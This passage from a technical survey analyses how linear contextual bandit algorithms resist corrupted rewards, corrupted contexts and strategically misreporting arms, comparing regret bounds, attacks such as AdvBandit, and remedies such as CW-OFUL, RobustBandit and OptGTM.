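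The learner receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it also plays arm 2 at most 8R times in the second world. Each forgery adds 1/4 to the attacker's total corruption, which is therefore at most 2R. In all other rounds the learner plays arm 1 and loses 1/8 each time. The table shows the results over a million rounds.

| Regret bound on clean data, R | Most plays of arm 2 | Highest attack cost | Lowest regret under attack |
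|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 124,500 |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |

A learner with lower regret on clean data can take less corruption to attack because it stops choosing an apparently bad arm sooner. The attacker then has fewer rewards to forge, and the learner has less chance to discover the arm's true value. This is the counting argument behind Contextual ACE, applied to promoting arm 1.

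The argument comes from Bogunovic et al., but their printed proof changes arm 2's feature vector between the two worlds. The learner sees feature vectors, so it could tell the worlds apart. He et al. repair the proof by keeping the vectors fixed and changing θ* instead. They also extend it to d arms with orthogonal vectors, where the attacker can target the suboptimal arm the learner tries least often and needs only corruption of order R/d to cause linear regret. CW-OFUL with C̄ = R/d tolerates corruption up to R/d while keeping its regret on clean data at order R, so its trade-off is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

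The lower bound applies only to strong adversaries. In the second world, the attacker is prepared to change arm 2's reward by 1/4 in every round, so C_weak is 250,000 over a million rounds. Against a weak adversary, the learner does not need to know the budget. He et al. note that combining CW-OFUL with an existing method for unknown budgets gives regret of order d√T + dC_weak.

### What random choice adds

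Until 2024, nobody knew whether a weak adversary was easier to resist than a strong one with the same budget. Liu and colleagues showed that it is when the set of arms is fixed. The best possible regret is of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary and d√T + √d·C_weak against a weak one. With 100 features and equal budgets, the corruption term is ten times smaller against the weak adversary.

Their algorithm is another form of phased elimination, but it draws an arm at random from the same distribution in every round of a phase instead of playing each arm a set number of times. The randomness is essential because a weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices and plan changes for only the arm that comes next. Then C_weak equals C, and the regret can again be of order dC_weak. LinUCB and CW-OFUL are both deterministic, so neither can achieve the better rate.

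Random choice helps when attackers must set up their tampering before they see the choice. For example, someone might program fake accounts to leave bad reviews before knowing which products the site will recommend. Random choice doesn't help in the same way against the poisoning attacks in earlier sections, because those attackers act after seeing the choice.

### When the available arms change

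Liu and colleagues list as an open problem the best possible regret rate against a weak adversary when feature vectors can change arbitrarily from round to round. CW-OFUL achieves d√T + dC_weak, and the best known lower bound is d√T + √d·C_weak, so the corruption terms differ by a factor of √d.

Some assumptions about how the vectors change make robust learning easier. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner that fits θ by least squares and always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward. They assume that every feature vector includes a random perturbation, so that even the vectors the learner selects vary in every direction. Let λ₀ be the smallest average squared variation in any direction. The regret is then of order

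( √(dT) + C log T ) / λ₀,

and the learner doesn't need to know C.

This is consistent with the lower bound for unknown budgets because, in the two-world example, playing arm 1 reveals nothing about arm 2. But when the vectors vary enough, every choice provides information about all of θ*, so the attacker can't hide an arm's true value by forging only that arm's rewards. The same happens in the attackability program when the target's feature vectors span the whole space and its genuine rewards determine θ*. The assumption of enough variation fails in the separate-parameter model, where an arm's block vector is zero outside its own block.

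In a simulation with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and an attack budget of 50, one of the attacks reversed the sign of every mean reward until the budget ran out. Regret was still growing linearly at the end without perturbations, but was nearly flat with large ones. Bogunovic and colleagues also ran a test on MovieLens, with an attack budget of 150, in which the learner chose among 30 random films in each of 20,000 rounds. The greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from every attack, including a version of Contextual ACE that lowered rivals' rewards to −1. This test added no perturbations, so the films were apparently varied enough for the learners to recover without them. The researchers caution that a stronger attack might still cause linear regret.

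*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) considers a set of available arms that changes according to a Markov chain. The next set depends on the current one, but not on the learner's choices. In the paper's application, a system chooses which sensors should track a moving vehicle, and the most useful sensors depend on where the vehicle has just been.

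Their method converts this problem into one with fixed arms. Each candidate parameter vector θ would select one feature vector from each available set, and the long-run average of these selections becomes one artificial arm. A standard algorithm for fixed arms chooses among the artificial arms, and the learner plays the best real arm for the corresponding θ. The algorithm receives each reward after a delay of order log T, by which time the chain's state is almost independent of its earlier state.

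Against a weak adversary with an unknown budget, the regret is of order d√T + d^(3/2) C_weak if the Markov chain forgets its past at a fixed rate. Buyukkalayci and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound of d^4.5 √T + d⁴ C_weak for arbitrary changes. For the same adversary, He and colleagues note a bound of d√T + dC_weak, which is smaller than both and doesn't require a Markov chain. For corrupted rewards, the new result is therefore mainly a way to reuse fixed-arm algorithms. The vehicle-tracking experiments did not include an attacker.

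### Rewards with extreme noise

The guarantees so far assume that very large noise values are extremely rare. This assumption can fail for financial returns or spending per customer, where a few observations may be far larger than the rest. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) assumes only that the noise has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, so its variance may be infinite.

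Their algorithm treats small prediction errors like ordinary regression but limits the influence of large ones, using a method known as the Huber loss. It also divides the errors by a scale that grows with the corruption budget and with uncertainty about the chosen feature vector, which has a similar effect to the weights in CW-OFUL. If the noise level stays bounded over time, the regret against a strong adversary is of order

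d T^(1/p) + d T^((2−p)/(2p)) · max(1, C).

With p = 2, this becomes d√T + dC for any C of at least 1. With p = 1.5 and a million rounds, T^(1/p) is 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the factor multiplying C is also ten times larger. Extreme noise therefore makes each unit of corruption more harmful, at least in this bound. For p below 2, the first term does not match the best lower bound, even without corruption.

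The algorithm doesn't need the exact value of C, but the operator must supply an upper bound on it. That upper bound then replaces C in the regret guarantee, so the limit for unknown budgets still applies.

Tani and Futami compared their algorithm with an earlier one that requires finite variance, using ten features, 20 arms, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of either 0 or 100. When the variance was finite, the two had similar regret, but the new algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster. Its computing time per round stays constant, while the earlier algorithm's grows with the number of past observations. When the variance was infinite, the earlier algorithm's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption. The new algorithm's regret was sublinear with and without corruption, although corruption increased it.

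### Low regret does not guarantee fair treatment

Regret measures only the reward the learner loses. A platform may also care whether it treats sellers or creators fairly. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies fairness in the separate-parameter model. It calls a learner fair if it gives one arm a higher probability than another only when the first arm truly has a higher mean reward in that context. With high probability, this must hold in every round and for every possible context, including contexts that rarely occur.

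The fair learner first chooses arms at random for on the order of log T rounds and makes an initial estimate for each arm. In later rounds, it uses these estimates to rule out arms that are clearly worse for the current user. It then re-estimates the remaining arms using all the data and links any two whose estimates are closer than a threshold. Every arm connected to the best one through a chain of links is chosen with the same probability. With estimates of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42 and a threshold of 0.05, for example, all three arms are equally likely to be chosen. The threshold shrinks like √(log T / t), so the learner starts to favour an arm only when the data justify it.

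This caution raises the regret from order log T to order log² T, and Zhang and Wang prove that no learner with the same fairness guarantee can do better. Both rates are far below √T because of three additional assumptions: contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, near-ties between arms are rare, and each arm is the best by a fixed margin for some share of users.

Zhang and Wang show that if the fair learner has no protection against corruption, an attacker whose budget grows at most logarithmically with T can make it take a number of unfair decisions proportional to T without changing the order of the regret. This is possible because a decision counts as unfair no matter how little reward it loses.

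Suppose two creators have mean rewards of 0.301 and 0.300 for a group that makes up 1% of viewers. If the learner always shows this group the slightly worse creator, it makes the wrong choice about 10,000 times in a million rounds but loses only 10 units of reward. Its selection rule is unfair in all million rounds under Zhang and Wang's definition, which covers every possible viewer, not just the current one.

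The initial estimates are a weak point because they come from only about log T rounds and the learner never updates them, although it uses them to rule out arms for the rest of the horizon. If an attacker forges rewards only in those rounds and each change has bounded size, the total corruption is at most about log T, but the resulting errors persist. Zhang and Wang describe another attack, which causes both persistent unfairness and linear regret.

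Their robust version adjusts its exploration and its thresholds to the budget C, so the operator must again anticipate how much an attacker will spend. It stays fair with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and its regret is of order

log² T + C.

Zhang and Wang prove a matching lower bound for budgets between 1 and T. Over a million rounds, log² T is about 190, so, ignoring constants, the corruption term dominates once C exceeds a few hundred.

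## Learning when contexts are corrupted or misreported

The guarantees for corrupted rewards assume that the learner sees the true contexts. If it sees a false context, it records that context with a reward that belongs to the true one, which distorts later estimates much as a forged reward would. A false context can also make the learner choose a worse arm in the current round, even if the learner knows θ* exactly. Suppose θ* = (1, 0), and two arms have feature vectors (0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0). If an attacker swaps the vectors, the learner picks the worse arm and loses 0.5 in expected reward.

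A learner that knew θ* would at least notice if an arm with an expected reward of 0.8 returned 0.3. While the learner is still estimating θ*, it has no reliable prediction to compare the reward with, because a low reward could result from either a false context or a wrong estimate.

The problem is easier if the learner eventually sees the true context. Yang and Ren (2021), in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, assume that this happens at the end of each round, as when a cloud operator predicts demand before choosing a data centre and measures it afterwards. The learner can then fit its reward model to correct data, so an incorrect context affects only the current choice. One of their algorithms maximizes the worst-case reward over the contexts that could be true, and the other minimizes the worst-case regret. Suppose arm A always earns 0.5, and arm B earns between 0.4 and 0.9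 depending on the true context. The first algorithm picks A, because B might earn only 0.4. The second picks B, because A could earn 0.4 less than the better arm, while B could earn at most 0.1 less. Yang and Ren prove that both algorithms eventually do as well as counterparts that know the reward function. Those counterparts can still lose reward in every round, because they also choose before the true context arrives.

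### Widening the confidence ellipsoid

Ding and colleagues study a learner that never sees the true context. They use the shared-parameter model and let the attacker change every arm's feature vector. Their total C̃ sums the lengths of all these changes over arms and rounds. If the operator knows an upper bound C̄ on C̃, the learner can run LinUCB with the radius

β + γC̄, where γ = √( Σ z̃_sᵀ V_s⁻¹ z̃_s ).

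Here z̃_s is the feature vector the learner recorded for the arm it chose in round s, and V_s is the learner's design matrix in that round. Up to logarithmic factors, γ is of order √d.

The proof treats the two kinds of harm separately. Since θ* has length at most 1, recording z̃ instead of the true vector z has the same effect on the regression as changing the reward by at most ‖z̃ − z‖. The wider radius allows for these errors, so the ellipsoid still contains θ* with high probability. As for the choice, the true regret in any round exceeds the regret computed from the false vectors by at most the changes made in that round. If C̄ is close to C̃, the total regret is of order

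d√T + dC̃√T.

In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) credit Ding and colleagues with a bound of order dC̃√T and say they know of no other work on adversarial context corruption. Ding and colleagues do give this bound, but it holds only when the operator knows a good upper limit on C̃. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) states the same condition when it reduces its problem to one with corrupted contexts.

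Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed T, and the bound is no better than this limit once C̃ reaches about √T/d. If an attacker changes contexts by a fixed amount in every round, C̃ grows in proportion to T, so the bound is uninformative for large T.

### A smaller bound from weighted regression

The same two steps give a much better result with CW-OFUL, the weighted version of LinUCB by He and colleagues. Because it allows arbitrary feature vectors in each round, it can take the false vectors at face value and treat each mismatch as a corrupted reward. With C̄ close to C̃, its regret on the false vectors is of order d√T + dC̃, and wrong choices add at most C̃. The total is still of order

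d√T + dC̃.

So the reward guarantees extend to contexts, but only after this conversion and only up to a total change the operator sets in advance. CW-OFUL appeared after the paper by Ding and colleagues. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite both papers but don't combine them.

Even with the extra factor K in the separate-parameter model, this bound limits the damage from ContextualConic, which defeats LinUCB with a total change of order log² T. To cause linear regret against CW-OFUL with C̄ = √T, an attack must change the contexts by more than √T in total.

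### Learning the budget from the rewards

When the budget is unknown, Ding and colleagues use a two-layer algorithm called RobustBandit. It starts with candidate budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to at least 2KT. It then divides the horizon into epochs of H rounds and repeats three steps.

1. The top layer picks a candidate budget at random, favouring candidates that have earned high rewards in earlier epochs.
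2. The bottom layer starts LinUCB afresh, with the radius widened for that candidate, and runs it for H rounds.
3. The top layer uses the total reward from the epoch to update the candidate's weight.

The top layer is Exp3, a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. It needs this property because an attacker can make a candidate do well in one epoch and badly in the next. Restarting LinUCB also discards any false records from earlier epochs. With H of order d√T, the regret is at most of order

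√d (C̃ + 1) T^(3/4) + d^(3/2) C̃ T^(1/4).

The table compares the three bounds for ten features and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms. Any value above 1,000,000 is empty.

| C̃ | LinUCB with wider radius, budget known | RobustBandit, budget unknown | CW-OFUL, budget known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 201,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 1,110,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 1,010,000 | 10,200,000 | 11,000 |

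RobustBandit's bound is informative only for C̃ below about 9. An operator who doesn't know the budget could instead run CW-OFUL with C̄ = √T = 1,000. Its regret would then be of order 20,000 for any C̃ up to 1,000, with no guarantee beyond that.

Ding and colleagues tested RobustBandit on simulated data and on ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, with 20 arms, ten features, a million rounds and an attack budget of 100. The theory gives no guarantee at these values. One attack replaced rewards with zero-mean noise, as Contextual ACE does, and the other lowered the chosen arm's reward to 0.01 below that of the worst arm. Both attacks acted only when the learner chose one of the ten best arms, and stopped when the budget ran out. In every test, RobustBandit had lower average regret over ten runs than LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a greedy learner.

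The caption of the RobustBandit results mentions attacks on contexts, but both attacks described in the paper alter rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how well RobustBandit performs when contexts are false, although its guarantee for that case was its main novelty.

A variant that never restarts LinUCB and picks a new candidate every round did even better, but it has no guarantee. Ding and colleagues explain that restarting throws away useful data. With restarts, the top layer also had little chance to learn, because by their formula an epoch lasts roughly 22,000 rounds. That leaves about 45 epochs to compare 28 candidates, 20 of them above the true budget.

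### A black-box attack on contexts

Telikani and Gandomi attacked RobustBandit with false contexts. Their method, AdvBandit, mainly targets learners that predict rewards with neural networks. The attacker observes contexts and the learner's choices, fits a model that imitates those choices, and refits it as the learner changes. The attacker then uses the model to compute changes to the context, of at most a fixed amount ε per feature, that should lead the learner to a poor arm.

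On data from the review site Yelp, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time against Neural-LinUCB, which applies LinUCB to features computed by a neural network. It succeeded less often against two learners designed to resist corruption, with rates of 58.2% against RobustBandit and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which also uses a neural network. Robustness may not explain the whole gap between Neural-LinUCB and RobustBandit, since RobustBandit also uses a simpler model of rewards.

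These rates are not comparable with those of the earlier attacks, where the attacker wants the same target arm in almost every round. AdvBandit instead targets whichever arm looks worst in the current context, and in the standard setting it attacks only 200 of 5,000 rounds. The results also don't contradict the theory for RobustBandit, because over 5,000 rounds RobustBandit's bound is vacuous once C̃ exceeds about 1.5, even with only ten features.

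In that standard setting, R-NeuralUCB's regret averaged 673 over three data sets. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the 200 attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of this. The rest came from rounds without an attack, either because the algorithm was still learning, because false records from attacked rounds still misled it, or both.

Telikani and Gandomi also offer a theory of when such attacks work, based on an "attackability margin":

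margin = Δ − 2Lε.

Δ is the true gap in mean reward between the best arm and the target, and L limits how fast the reward can change with the context. The paper describes a positive margin as meaning that ε is large enough to close the gap, but the formula implies the opposite. Changing the contexts by ε can lower the best arm's apparent reward and raise the target's, each by at most Lε. If Δ = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the margin is positive, at 0.3, but the attacker can reduce the gap by at most 0.2.

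The mistake also affects the paper's lower bound on the learner's regret, which grows with the number of attacks times the average positive margin. If ε = 0, the attacker changes nothing and the margin is at its largest, so with enough "attacks" the bound would predict linear regret for an undisturbed learner. The success rates don't depend on this theorem. A small perturbation can also succeed where the formula predicts failure, because L describes the true rewards, and a neural network's estimates may change faster than those rewards do.

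### When arms describe themselves

In many markets, the false descriptions come from the arms. Sellers write their own product pages and want the platform to show their products more often. Kleine Buening and colleagues model each arm as an agent that sees its own true feature vector, reports any vector it likes, and tries to be chosen as often as possible. The reward still depends on the true vector. All arms share one parameter θ*, and there is no limit on how much they can misreport.

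The agents are assumed to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no arm can be chosen more often by changing only its own strategy. If the learner knows θ* and picks the arm with the highest reported value, then in equilibrium every arm reports the vector with the highest possible value, and the learner can only choose at random. With five arms truly worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its average reward is 0.5, which gives a regret of 400,000 over a million rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that LinUCB and RobustBandit have linear regret for the same reason.

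Their remedy is a threat. The learner announces in advance that it will permanently drop any arm whose rewards fall too far short of its reports. If the learner knows θ*, it drops an arm as soon as

Σ (reported mean reward) > Σ (observed reward) + 2√(n log T),

where both sums cover the n rounds in which it chose the arm. The last term allows for noise, and a dishonest arm can exploit it. Over a million rounds, an arm chosen 10,000 times can exaggerate by about 0.074 per round on average, and one chosen 250,000 times by only 0.015. Lying can therefore win an arm only on the order of √T extra selections from an honest rival.

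When θ* is unknown, the learner uses the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM). It fits a separate ridge regression to each arm's own reports and rewards, and chooses the remaining arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It drops an arm when the sum of the arm's lower confidence bounds exceeds the right-hand side above. The learner must compute each lower bound from the estimate it had at the time. With the latest estimate, the test would miss most lies, because that estimate is fitted to the past rewards.

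OptGTM fits a separate parameter for each arm instead of recovering θ*. If an arm always reports double its true features, its fitted parameter is halved and the predictions stay correct. The total change to the contexts can therefore be arbitrarily large. OptGTM limits how many selections an arm can gain by misreporting, and this limit replaces a corruption budget.

The replacement works only for agents that want to be chosen and write their own reports. An outsider could get a seller dropped by inflating its features after a long period of honest reports.

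### What honesty costs

If all arms report truthfully, OptGTM's regret is of order d√(KT), and no arm can gain more than that many selections by lying. The factor √K arises because OptGTM fits a separate regression for each arm. In any equilibrium, the regret is at most of order dK²√(KT). Most of this bound comes from rounds in which the learner has already dropped the best arm for the current user. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe that the factor K² is an artefact of their proof.

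The simulation used five arms with five features over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds. After each epoch, the arms adjusted their reports in whatever direction got them chosen more often. LinUCB did better than OptGTM while the arms were honest, but by the last epoch it was almost as bad as choosing at random. OptGTM's regret hardly changed, although the arms still misreported. With these settings, the general regret bound is about 28,000, nearly three times the number of rounds, so the theory doesn't explain why OptGTM did well.

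Truth-telling is only an approximate equilibrium because the learner's allowance for noise always lets some small lies go undetected. When there is no noise and θ* is known, the learner can make the equilibrium exact by dropping an arm at the first mismatch and choosing at random among the remaining arms in the last K + 1 rounds. A lie then gains an arm at most one extra selection, while an honest arm can expect at least (K + 1)/K selections in those final rounds, which is more than one. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no no-regret learner can make truth-telling an exact equilibrium when rewards are noisy and θ* is unknown.

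### Modest lies and coordinated lies

The guarantees assume that arms never undersell themselves. For OptGTM, the upper confidence bound of the reported vector must be at least the arm's true mean reward in every round. But an arm can gain by underselling. Suppose arm 1 is worth 1 to half of all users and 0 to the rest, and arm 2 is worth 0.25 to everyone. If arm 1 always reports 0.5, it looks better than arm 2 for every user, and its average reward matches the report. The learner then always chooses arm 1 and loses 0.25 on each user for whom arm 1 is worth 0.

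Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that when rewards are clicks, a learner can't tell this arm from an honest one worth 0.5. In their version, arm 1's value alternates between 0 and 1, so its clicks would alternate too, and the learner could tell the two arms apart. The argument works if the value is random in each round.

Another objection, from Li and Zhong (2026) in *MESHA*, is that the proof for OptGTM assumes that each arm's reports, combined with some fixed parameter for that arm, reproduce its true mean rewards exactly. Every arm would then pass the check automatically, and the threat would have no effect. If they are right, the regret bound needs a strong assumption beyond those stated with it.

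*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each agent against a regression on the data of all the others. With N agents, the regret is of order d√T if everyone is honest and d√T + √(NT) in every equilibrium. The second bound assumes that the shared estimates stay reliable while agents lie and that they don't collude. To see why these assumptions matter, suppose there is one feature and θ* = 1. An honest agent is worth 0.5, and two others are worth 0.4 but report 0.8. If most of the data come from these two, the fitted parameter is about 0.5. It predicts 0.4 for each liar, which matches their rewards, but only 0.25 for the honest agent. OptGTM's separate regressions would rank the honest agent first.

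In Verma and colleagues' simulations, COBRA had lower regret than LinUCB and OptGTM. However, the dishonest agents in that comparison all exaggerated by between 10% and 20%, so no agent gained an advantage of more than about 9% over another.

Lies can also stop a learner from ever trying an arm. Li and Zhong study a learner that has T rounds to find the best arm, and show that methods which plan their sampling from the reported vectors are vulnerable. Suppose the best arm honestly reports (0.5, 0) and is worth 0.5, while two rivals worth 0.45 report (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3). The best arm's vector is a scaled-down average of the other two, so the standard design samples only the rivals. The fitted parameter is (0.75, 0), which predicts the rivals' rewards correctly and gives the best arm only 0.375. No comparison of reports with rewards can expose the rivals, because their reports fit. (In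 Li and Zhong's own example the best arm misreports as well, but the attack doesn't need its help.)

MESHA avoids this by sampling all remaining arms equally often. After each stage, it drops the weaker half, along with any arm that fails a check like OptGTM's. In simulations with eight arms and three features, it chose the wrong arm in 5.6% of trials after 800 rounds, while the design-based method failed in almost every trial.

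The threat of exclusion does not deter agents who appear only once, such as users who misstate their preferences. For these private contexts, *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) builds on Thompson sampling and solves a linear program in each round to set the choice probabilities so that no agent gains by lying.
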